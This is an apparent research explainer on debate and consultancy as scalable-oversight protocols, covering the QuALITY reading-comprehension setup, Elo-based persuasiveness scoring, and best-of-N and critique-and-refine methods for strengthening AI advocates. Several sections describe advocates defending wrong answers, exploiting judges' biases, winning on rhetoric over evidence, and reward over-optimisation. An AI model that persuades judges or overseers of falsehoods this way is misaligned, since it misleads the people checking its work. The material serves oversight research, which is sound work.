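# Making AI advocates more persuasive at inference time as a stand-in for more capable ones

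## Why oversight experiments need stronger advocates, and how persuasiveness is scored

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its work. Much of language model training depends on such checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they grade highly. This works as long as the graders can tell a true answer from a false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when graders can't, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

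Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one remedy in 2018. Two equally capable models, called advocates, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who is weaker or less informed than either reads the arguments and picks an answer. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an expert opponent can expose an advocate's false claims, and a judge who couldn't have answered the question alone can still answer it by reading their arguments.

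The advocates that most need this kind of oversight are much stronger than any that exist, so nobody can run the decisive experiment yet. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as an existing model made more persuasive at inference time (while it runs, with no further training). Whether this stand-in is a fair preview of a more capable model depends a good deal on what the advocates can see that the judge can't, and on how researchers measure persuasiveness.

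### Two protocols and one question

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a debate about a science-fiction story in which two visitors from other planets meet in Tangier. Paul says he is doing research for a meat trust, since his people eat protein and have a taste for humanoid flesh. The narrator replies that he is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The question is "What is Paul doing in Tangier?" The judge, who has not read the story, must choose between the right answer, that Paul is looking for a source of protein, and the wrong one, that he is scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

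In a debate, each answer gets its own advocate. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds. In each round, both advocates wrote at the same time, seeing only what the other had written in earlier rounds, and each could plan in a scratchpad hidden from the judge and the opponent. After the last round, the judge read the transcript and decided. Here the human judge chose the tourists, with 55% confidence. The advocate for the wrong answer had quoted the line about thrill tourists and attributed it to Paul. Its opponent correctly objected that the narrator speaks that line, but then kept repeating one quotation about meat when a different excerpt might have shown who was talking.

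That failure is typical. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and in 67% of them the advocate for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. This is a practical reason to want better advocates before deciding whether debate works.

In consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. In the Tangier case, the judge might hear only from the advocate for the tourists and would have to work out without help that the line belongs to somebody else. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which an expert that nobody can fully trust talks to a person who can't check what it says. They acknowledged that real RLHF models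 may well be right more than half the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, criticize the forced wrong answers, arguing that consultancy looks artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse. They let the consultant argue for its own solution instead. They also change the debates, so that one model proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. How the consultant's answer is chosen affects what a comparison between the protocols shows. Ordering the consultant to mislead half the time measures how badly one-sided advice can go wrong, while letting it defend its own answer is closer to how a developer would collect grades.

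Judges may be people or models. Model judges favour longer arguments and sometimes favour an answer because of its position, so experimenters have to control for both. Khan and colleagues had model judges decide each debate twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. They also capped arguments at 150 words in debate and 300 in consultancy, so that the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol.

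### A story the judge can't read

The Tangier question comes from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset commonly used in this work. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had writers read a whole text and then write multiple-choice questions about it. One group of checkers answered with unlimited time, while another had only 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. The HARD half of the dataset, 3,360 of 6,737 questions, contains those that most of the hurried group got wrong. Readers with the full text reached 89.1% accuracy on a sample of the HARD questions.

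Khan and colleagues filtered the questions further, keeping those that every unhurried checker had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or so of context. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the wrong one that checkers had found most tempting. This gives the dishonest side a plausible answer to defend, which matters because models trained to be honest often give up when told to defend an obvious falsehood. The stories are science fiction from Project Gutenberg, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 5,000 words.

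Fiction is useful for these experiments because general knowledge is nearly useless for answering questions about it. Before the arguments began, judges in Michael and colleagues' study put the probability within five points of 50% in 91% of debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a model judge scored 48%, about chance, with neither the story nor advocates, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Those scores are the floor and rough ceiling for the judge's accuracy with advocates.

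A judge who can't see the story can't catch an invented quotation, so the advocates get a quotation tool. An advocate puts tags around any words it claims to take from the story. A program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The experimenters tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. With the early instructions, model judges still gave fabricated quotations as much credit as real ones, and the marks had no effect until Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt.

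The tool checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story. In the Tangier debate both advocates' quotations passed because both lines are in the story, and the judge wrote that seeing the tourist line fully highlighted was the deciding factor. The whole set-up still depends on the tool. Khan and colleagues note that without some such check, an advocate for the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right.

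### An information gap is not a capability gap

Hiding the story creates an information gap between the advocates, who can read it, and the judge, who cannot. The advocates need not be more capable than the judge, and in Khan and colleagues' main experiments the judge and the advocates were often the same model, GPT-4-Turbo. The worry behind scalable oversight also includes a capability gap, in which the judge and the advocates see the same material but the advocates reason about it better.

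Researchers settled on the information gap largely because using a weaker judge instead didn't work at the time. Khan and colleagues first tried GPT-4 advocates with a weaker Claude 2 judge on general-knowledge questions, without hiding any information, and the judge did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that the weaker model was too poor at weighing arguments. Hiding a story from the judge makes it consider the advocates' arguments, which it could otherwise ignore by answering from its own knowledge. Hiding the text also lets experimenters use the best available model as the judge.

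By 2026, models had improved enough for capability gaps to give more interesting, though mixed, results. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the full programming or logic problem along with the stronger model's solution, and measured the gap by how often each model solved such problems alone. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairings, but the size of the gap does not explain which three. On programming problems, debate helped with a pair of Qwen models that solved 73.7% and 65.2%, but made no detectable difference with a pair of OpenAI's open models that had nearly the same gap, at 67.7% and 59.0%. The pairings where debate helped differed from the others in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in whether the judge checked the critic's objections or merely summarised them. Five pairings are not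 many, as the paper grants, but the result suggests that "more capable" is too coarse a description of what makes an advocate useful.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran into the other difficulty, that a judge may not need help. They used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate in debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, and asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, when the experimenters had not planted any belief in it, was right about 85% of the time before the debate and 79% afterwards, a drop just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues conclude that every available way of imitating the gap between people and far more capable systems is imperfect, because the real gap will probably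 span knowledge, reasoning and persuasion.

### The stand-in argument

A protocol's score with today's advocates is of limited interest by itself, because it doesn't show whether judges will find the truth more or less often as advocates get stronger. Michael and colleagues ran into this limitation in 2023, when they found no difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 as the advocate. They suggested that the model might not yet argue or deceive well enough for the protocol to matter. With human advocates, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

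They used skilled humans as a stand-in for future AI. This is a good stand-in in some ways, but data collection was slow, running from February to August 2023, and the method can't test advocates beyond human skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead studies debate across many pairings of stronger and weaker models, which gives a trend but can't test advocates stronger than the best model available. Making a single model more persuasive is cheaper than using skilled humans and finer-grained than comparing different models, since an experimenter can increase persuasiveness a little at a time.

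Future advocates will be more capable than present ones, and therefore better at persuading judges. Researchers can imitate this by making present advocates more persuasive and measuring how the judge's accuracy changes. If accuracy rises in debate, then debate should serve judges better as models improve. If it falls in consultancy, then trusting a single adviser should become more dangerous.

Nobody seriously disputes that advocates will become more capable. Claude Opus 4.5, which Carro and colleagues use, is already much more capable than the GPT-4-Turbo of the 2024 experiments. But the case for testing with stronger advocates also depends on the claim that more capable models are more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite measurements within Anthropic's Claude family in which persuasiveness grew with model size and capability. Persuasiveness also depends on other factors, such as whether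 a model will defend a position it believes is false. A very capable model that concedes whenever it has to defend a falsehood is a poor advocate for half of its assignments. An earlier paper from Carro's group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), reports this effect.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that persuasiveness added by other means resembles the persuasiveness that comes with capability. This doesn't follow from more capable advocates being more persuasive. A more capable advocate in the Tangier debate might have found an excerpt that settled who was speaking. An advocate that had merely become more persuasive might have done the same, or might have just sounded more certain. Sounding more certain is rhetorical polish, which raises the judge's approval without giving the judge better grounds for a decision.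 Worse, an advocate might learn judge exploitation, triggering the judge's systematic errors so that approval rises while accuracy falls. The method's value depends on how much of the added persuasiveness comes from giving the judge better grounds.

### Win rates and Elo ratings

Experimenters measure an advocate's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks the answer it defends. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a raw count would favor an advocate assigned the easier ones. Khan and colleagues therefore run every match twice on the same questions, swapping the advocates' sides, and average the two results. An advocate whose average is above 50% is the more persuasive of the pair.

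A little algebra shows what this average contains. Call the advocates X and Y. Let p be the judge's accuracy when X defends the right answers and Y the wrong ones, and let q be the accuracy when they swap. X wins in the first case when the judge is right, and in the second when the judge is wrong, so

X's win rate = (p + (1 − q)) / 2.

If p is 85% and q is 65%, X wins 60% of the debates and the judge is right in 75% of them. If p is 60% and q is 40%, X still wins 60%, but the judge is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. With a perfect judge, p and q would both be 100% and every advocate would win exactly 50% of its debates, however eloquent. Greater persuasiveness therefore doesn't mathematically require greater accuracy, and any link between them is a finding about particular advocates, judges and questions.

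An experimenter can compute the win rate without knowing which answers are right, just by recording whose answer the judge picked. Khan and colleagues wanted this property because the oversight problem is about questions with no answer key. They also warn against tuning advocates for judge accuracy even where a key is available. If the advocate for the wrong answer always concedes, accuracy reaches 100% but the protocol has achieved nothing, since in real use nobody could rely on the model to know which side should concede. A win rate averaged over both sides penalises conceding.

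With many advocates, pairwise win rates become unwieldy, and researchers summarise them as Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each advocate gets a single number. If advocates 1 and 2 have ratings E1 and E2, the formula predicts that

advocate 1's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated advocate should win 64% of the time. The predicted win rate is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 50% for equal ratings. Only differences between ratings affect the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Khan and colleagues set it at the plain Claude 2.1 model. They fitted the ratings by minimizing the squared error between predicted and observed win rates.

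The observed win rates come from cross-play, in which different advocates argue against each other. Khan and colleagues ran 40 of the 190 possible pairings among their 20 advocates, using a Swiss-style tournament that repeatedly matches advocates with similar records. Carro's group ran every pairing and had each advocate argue both positions.

A rating depends on the judge as well as the advocate. In one of the 40 pairings, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo competed against a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The weaker model won 18% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Under the Elo formula, those win rates imply rating gaps of about 260 and 145 points, respectively.

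In self-play, two copies of the same advocate argue opposite sides, and the experimenter records how often the judge picks the right answer. Neither copy can be more persuasive than the other, so their win rates don't measure persuasiveness. Unlike cross-play, self-play requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues calculated persuasiveness ratings from 291 cross-play questions and judge accuracy from a separate 400 self-play questions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used the same two measures on QuALITY. Consultancy has no opposing advocate and therefore no cross-play, so persuasiveness is scored as the consultant's win rate, averaged over assignments to right and wrong answers.

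An experimenter with an answer key can also fit two ratings for each advocate, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. The difference between them is called the truth advantage. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the truth advantage and judge accuracy both rose as advocates became more persuasive.

They produced their range of advocates by three methods, alone and in combination. Best-of-N sampling draws N candidate arguments from a model and uses only the one scored highest by a preference model, which is usually a model prompted to assess arguments as the judge would. In critique-and-refine, a critic comments on a draft argument and the advocate rewrites it in response. The third method replaces the base model, the language model that the advocate runs on, with a stronger one.

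## Best-of-N sampling against a preference model

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of the three methods. It leaves the base model unchanged and makes the advocate more persuasive by generating several drafts and keeping only the one that the preference model scores highest. It produced the four most persuasive advocates in the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran in December 2023, according to the combined ranking of three model judges.

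### From 48 drafts to one argument

To write an advocate's opening argument with N set to 16, Khan and colleagues generate 48 drafts, three times as many as they need, because some will miss the word limit. The prompt specifies about 100 words, and a filter rejects any draft under 70 or over 150. Without the filter, the procedure would partly select for length, because the judge prefers longer arguments. If fewer than 16 drafts pass, the program adds rejected drafts to reach 16. It truncates those that are too long and closes any quotation that the cut has split, so that the quotation tool can still check it.

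The program then removes each draft's private planning and runs the quotation tool on the rest. Like the judge, the preference model hasn't read the story, so it depends on the verified and unverified marks.

The opponent's argument for the current round doesn't exist yet, so the program puts a dummy line in its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In later rounds, the preference model's input also includes the real arguments from earlier rounds, followed by the new draft and the dummy line.

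The preference model is GPT-4-Turbo with almost the same instructions as the judge, except that it must reply with a single letter, A or B. The program scores each of the 16 drafts by the log probability (natural logarithm) that the model assigns to the letter of the advocate's answer, because the model might reply with the same letter for every draft. OpenAI's interface reported log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so if the advocate's letter is not among them, the draft scores −100 and is effectively eliminated. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript.

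Both advocates do this in all three rounds, so a debate at N = 16 takes 288 drafts and 96 scorings to produce six arguments.

The preference model's scores only roughly predict the judge's verdict, even when the same model is used for both roles. The judge reasons step by step before deciding and sees a real opponent's arguments, while the preference model answers immediately and sees no substantive argument from the opponent in that round.

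### A worked example

Khan and colleagues print two drafts from a debate about how a story's narrator, Corrigan, feels about a man named Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. Both drafts argue that Corrigan doesn't admire Gorb. The first quotes Corrigan's objection to "getting bilked" and his curt goodbye. The second quotes Corrigan saying he "wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually."

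The first draft's log probability is −0.00015 and the second's is −0.0476. To turn a log probability into a probability, raise e (about 2.718) to that power:

e^(−0.00015) ≈ 0.9998, or 99.98%

e^(−0.0476) ≈ 0.954, or 95.4%

The first draft wins. The gap is less than five percentage points, but the total probability of other replies falls from 4.6% to 0.015%, roughly a 300-fold drop.

The second draft may have lost because it claims that Corrigan never expresses admiration, right after quoting him on Gorb's cleverness. But the first draft could also have won because of its tone. The preference model outputs only a score, so the procedure doesn't show whether a draft won on better evidence or on rhetorical polish.

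### How much pressure N applies

A larger N moves the advocate's arguments further from what the base model would normally write. The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-N,

divergence from the base model ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula can be derived by ranking every argument the model might write by its preference score. An argument's percentile in this ranking, u, runs from 0 to 1, and a single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N drafts falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so the density of the winner's percentile is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning drafts, or log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u.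 The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit the formula to an appendix of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Researchers treated it as exact for several years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Its divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because sampling more drafts can at most make it always return the better output. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound differently and adds bounds for other measures of divergence. The formula is nearly exact when drafts rarely repeat, and 100-word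 arguments should rarely repeat.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to interpret a divergence measured in nats. If someone keeps drawing drafts until one lands in a chosen subset, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that subset's probability. A divergence of 1.84 nats is therefore as large a shift as drawing at random from the top 16% of arguments.

If there are no ties, the chosen draft outranks a fresh one from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best and N of them are from the original set. Beirami and colleagues prove that this too is an upper bound, because ties reduce the probability.

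| N | Divergence, at most (nats) | Equivalent to drawing from the top | Chance of outranking a fresh draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 53% | 80% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 30% | 89% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 16% | 94% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 8% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Doubling the number of drafts, N, adds at most 0.69 nats of optimisation, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 drafts per argument. OpenAI therefore considers the method suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

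### Why a better-ranked argument may not change the verdict

The 94% in the table describes the preference model's own ranking, so it doesn't imply that an advocate using best-of-16 would win 94% of its debates against a single-draft version of itself. The reasoning behind that figure also predicts that the best of M drafts outranks the best of N with probability M/(M + N). Khan and colleagues' tournament allows a rough comparison with actual verdicts.

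| Match | Predicted by the ranking | Won, with GPT-4-Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 against a single draft | 94% | 77% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against a single draft | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 80% | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-8 | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 against best-of-16 | 67% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the predictions concern single arguments, while a debate has three rounds. Still, every observed win rate is much closer to 50% than the ranking would suggest.

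One reason is that a ranking ignores the size of the gaps. In the Gorb example, the preference model strongly favoured the advocate's answer after reading either draft, so swapping them would probably not have changed the verdict. The choice of draft changes the verdict only when the judge is close enough to undecided for the gap between drafts to sway it.

Another reason is that the judge decides many debates by the answers rather than by how well they are argued. If the judge picks the same answer before and after the advocates swap sides, each advocate wins once, however much better one of them argues. Suppose the judge does this on 38% of questions and follows the preference model's ranking on the rest. The best-of-16 advocate then wins half of the 38% and 94% of the remaining 62%, or 77% overall, which happens to match the GPT-3.5-Turbo result. The real judge surely doesn't follow such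 a simple rule, but the example shows how a large advantage in ranking can become a modest one in verdicts.

Khan and colleagues also found that the scores of an advocate's 16 drafts varied much more when it was defending the wrong answer, so selecting the best draft can raise the score further in that case. They suggest that there are many poor ways to argue for a wrong answer, and that best-of-N discards them.

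### Choosing N, the temperature and the budget

Persuasiveness kept rising with N up to 16 in Khan and colleagues' experiments, which supports using a large N. For GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 did no better than best-of-16, but they also raised the temperature between the two. A higher temperature lets a model depart more freely from its most likely next word, which makes its drafts more varied. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 for single drafts, 0.8 for N up to 16 and 1.0 for N = 32. They suspect that the last increase may have made the arguments too varied for further gains.

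Best-of-N sampling needs varied drafts, since choosing among 16 near-copies would achieve little. A higher temperature adds variety but makes the typical draft less reliable. Khan and colleagues used small four-player tournaments to choose a temperature of 0.8, which gave robust improvements at every N they tried. The tournament has no best-of-32 advocate at 0.8, so its results can't separate the effect of the larger N from that of the higher temperature.

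Temperature doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because best-of-16 won only 50.4% of its debates against best-of-8, and both ran at 0.8. With 291 questions argued from both sides, the sampling error is around two percentage points, so a small real gain could have gone undetected. Even so, GPT-4-Turbo's returns seem to have been shrinking before the temperature changed. The step from single drafts to any larger N has the same confound, because the temperature doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Holding the temperature fixed would give a clean curve, and running the N on either side of each change at both temperatures would at least help separate the two effects.

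Cost is the main argument for a small N. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran a minimal version of the experiment with N = 1, using GPT-4-Turbo in every role and 40 questions under each of six protocols. The run took about four hours and cost around $60. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates, compared with 40% when it had neither the story nor any advocates. With only 40 questions, the standard error is about six points, so the result is little evidence of whether selection would have helped. It shows that debate can work without selection, and that an N = 1 baseline is cheap enough for any best-of-N study to include.

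OpenAI describes an estimator that reduces the number of drafts needed to compare several values of N. It draws one pool of samples and works out, for every smaller N, how often each sample would be the best of a random subset of that size. With a pool of four and N = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked sample is never the best of its pair, the next is best in one pair, the third in two and the top sample in three. Averaging their results with weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 gives the expected result of best-of-2 without drawing new samples. This suits a single argument that the judge can assess in isolation. It saves less in a three-round debate, because each choice of opening changes what both advocates write next.

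### Matching the preference model to the judge

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both the preference model and the main judge. They found that using the same model for both gave the largest gains in Elo rating and judge accuracy. This choice also fits the experiment's purpose, which was to simulate advocates optimised against their judge.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much it mattered that the same model chose and judged the arguments. They repeated the self-play debates with GPT-4-Turbo still judging, but had the arguments chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version of the model without the later training that turns it into an assistant. Accuracy was lower, and it rose less clearly with the strength of the advocates. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences, since the draft one model finds most persuasive may not be the other's favourite.

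That explanation is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers didn't measure the advocates' persuasiveness again after changing the preference model. The plot uses Elo ratings from the original tournament, and some of those advocates may have become less persuasive under the new selector. Second, the experiment changed the selector's quality as well as its match to the judge. Given the preference prompt, GPT-4-Base favoured the answer labelled A so strongly that it always chose it. A constant bias needn't spoil the ranking of drafts that all defend the same answer, but it is a reason to doubt the scores.

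The argument against using the same model to choose drafts and judge debates is that it rewards whatever sways that model, even when the model is mistaken. If best-of-N improves an advocate's win rate only with the model that chose the drafts, the advocate has adapted to that model and may be no better at arguing. Khan and colleagues therefore gave the same transcripts to other judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's best-of-16 version beat its single-draft version 77% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo judging, 73% with Claude 2.1 and 64% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the gain remained with Claude 2.1 and about half with GPT-3.5-Turbo, although a weaker judge also gives noisier verdicts, which pull every win rate towards 50%.

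There are also signs that best-of-N sampling adapts arguments to the preference model. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth of 20 advocates when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues think the lower rankings were likely caused by a mismatch between the preference model and the judge.

A preference model can't exactly match a human judge, and in the main human trial GPT-4-Turbo chose the arguments that people read. It is probably best to select arguments with the judge's own model, which applies the most pressure, and then have at least one unrelated judge read the same transcripts.

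### Over-optimising the preference model

A preference model's score is a computable proxy for something experimenters care about. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In best-of-N sampling, with enough drafts, the top score tends to go to a draft that the proxy overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's worth.

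Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model (a model trained to score responses as people would) define the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those to pick the best of N responses. The true score rose with N and then fell, following the curve

true score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies with more training data gave better true scores. Using a larger model to write the responses barely changed the divergence at which the score peaked, though they tried only two sizes.

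For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring responses. Random error alone would not be enough. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with equal variance, then half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines.

The problem has persisted with newer models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model answer grade-school mathematics problems and used a reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. To penalize unusual answers, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. They then subtract the network's prediction error, which is larger for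 atypical answers, from the reward model's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On the harder tasks, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while choosing by the penalty alone kept it at 22.1%, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score under best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This makes the best N fairly easy to find, but only for someone who has true scores for a sample of responses.

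In a debate experiment, the true score depends on the experimenter's aim. If the aim is to make advocates persuasive, the true score is the judge's verdict, and over-optimisation would cause the win rate to fall as N grows. An experimenter who wants to find the truth has to treat the judge's verdict as a proxy too, and could only detect accuracy falling while the win rate kept rising by using an answer key.

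Khan and colleagues' advocates showed no clear fall in win rate up to N = 32. That is 2.5 nats of optimisation, well short of the roughly 6 nats (N = 1,000) at which Gao and colleagues began extrapolating their curve. The levelling off at N = 16 looks more like diminishing returns than over-optimisation. But the safe range depends on the preference model, and a poor enough one could lower the win rate even when choosing among only a few drafts. Results at 2.5 nats also don't show what would happen under much heavier optimisation.

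### What selection can't supply

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the base model already produces, so increasing N does not help if the model never produces a decisive quotation. If the quotation appears in one draft out of ten, at least one of 16 drafts will contain it 81% of the time. If it appears in one out of a hundred, the figure is 15%, and doubling N to 32 raises it only to 28%.

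*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) makes the limitation precise using coverage, which measures how much probability the base model gives to good responses. It proves that poor coverage and errors in the proxy together limit what any method of sampling and scoring can guarantee, however many samples it draws. It also proves that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N can achieve the best possible guarantee, but only when the base model's coverage meets a demanding standard.

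In the tournament, choosing the best of 16 drafts made GPT-3.5-Turbo far more persuasive than using a single draft did. Even with 16 drafts, it won only 42% of its debates against single drafts from Claude 2.1, with GPT-4-Turbo judging.

Even when one of the drafts is good, the preference model still has to pick it. The model has no access to the story, so it can compare the quotations in the drafts but can't detect that a better one was left out. In the Tangier debate, it could have favoured a draft with an excerpt showing who was speaking, but it couldn't have prompted the advocate to look for one. It also has to choose a whole draft, so it can't combine the best quotation from one with a better explanation of that quotation from another.

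## Critique-and-refine loops

Unlike best-of-N sampling, critique-and-refine can in principle add a quotation that none of the drafts contains, because the critic reads the story and tells the advocate what to change. In the Tangier debate, a critic could have pointed to the line just before Paul's answer: "'What're you doing here on Earth?' I asked him." Quoting that question with the reply would have shown the judge who was looking for meat.

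The method has two main forerunners. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, criticise summaries and rewrite them in response to a criticism. They sampled several critiques of each summary and used the one the model rated most helpful. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it, with no extra training. Khan and colleagues' debate loop takes its selection of critiques from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues. With only one critique, the loop amounts to a single turn of Self-Refine.

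### From draft to rewrite

For each argument in a debate, the loop has four steps:

1. The advocate writes one or more drafts. If there are several, the preference model picks the most persuasive, as in best-of-N.
2. The critic, which has the story and the transcript, writes several critiques of that draft. The prompt limits each one to two bullet points and 150 words.
3. GPT-4-Turbo reads each critique and answers Y or N to whether it would help the advocate. The program keeps the critique with the highest log probability for "Y".
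4. The advocate rewrites the draft in response to that critique, producing as many rewrites as there were drafts. The preference model picks the most persuasive rewrite.

The critic is instructed above all to point out better quotations, and also to flag quotations that are unverified, repeated or accidentally helpful to the other side.

Like the preference model, the model that chooses among critiques hasn't seen the story, so it can't check whether a suggested quotation is the best one available, or even real. In the Tangier case, it might have chosen a fluent critique about tone over one that supplied the narrator's question.

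The last step also compares the rewrites only with one another, not with the draft they replace, so a bad critique can leave the advocate worse off than before. Saunders and colleagues let models keep their original summary if it scored better. When models were forced to accept the rewrite, small ones did exceptionally badly. Adding the original draft to the final comparison would be an easy safeguard, since it needs no further calls to the advocate or critic.

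### How rewriting goes wrong

The most troublesome failure is concession, in which an advocate for the wrong answer stops arguing for it. Khan and colleagues saw this more often with critique-and-refine, because the critic sometimes asked for evidence that the story doesn't contain. In consultancy, a minor prompt edit sometimes caused concessions on another 2–3% of all questions.

Concessions make a protocol look better than it is. If a judge is right in 70% of debates, and the advocate for the wrong answer then starts conceding in a random tenth of them, accuracy rises to 73%, assuming the judge gets all the conceded debates right. Concessions affect consultancy more. If the judge is right 80% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer and 30% when it defends the wrong one, the average is 55%. If a tenth of the consultants defending wrong answers concede, the 30% becomes 37%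 and the average becomes 58.5%. The gain is larger, with half as many concessions, because the judge would otherwise have got most of those cases wrong.

A warning sign is accuracy rising while the advocate's win rate falls. Khan and colleagues saw this when they gave the dishonest side its own prompt, with tips on deception. Accuracy improved, usually because advocates admitted they had the wrong answer. The researchers went back to identical prompts for both sides and tuned them for persuasiveness.

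In the loop, they repeated the assigned answer in the rewriting prompt, told the advocate not to concede, and allowed it to ignore any advice that would compromise its case. They told the critic to be constructive and, if the story offers no supporting quotation, to suggest a strategy that doesn't need one. This keeps the debate going, but it amounts to coaching the advocate to argue without evidence.

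Some rewrites revealed the procedure by opening with words like "The critique suggests". Advocates for the wrong answer did this more often, so the phrase could have helped the judge identify the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues banned such openings and rejected rewrites that contained the word "critique".

Misquotation by the critic was harder to fix. If an advocate copies a garbled quotation from a critique, the quotation is marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues list this as something still to improve. Running the quotation tool on the critiques before choosing one would probably catch most cases.

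Rewrites also got longer, since advocates tend to add words in response to the critic's points without cutting any. In early experiments the longer rewrites won more often than the originals, but because the judge favored length, the researchers couldn't tell whether the rewrites were better or just longer. They therefore limited critiques to two bullet points, since advocates given five tried to act on all of them and exceeded the word limit. Even with the 150-word cap, advocates using critiques wrote longer arguments on average, so length may account for some of the remaining gain.

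### Sixteen calls, spent two ways

A fair comparison with best-of-N has to count the cost. The advocate writes its drafts, the critic writes its critiques, and the advocate writes as many rewrites as it wrote drafts, so

calls = 2 × number of arguments + number of critiques.

Four arguments and eight critiques take 4 + 8 + 4 = 16 calls, the same as best-of-16. One argument and 16 critiques take 18.

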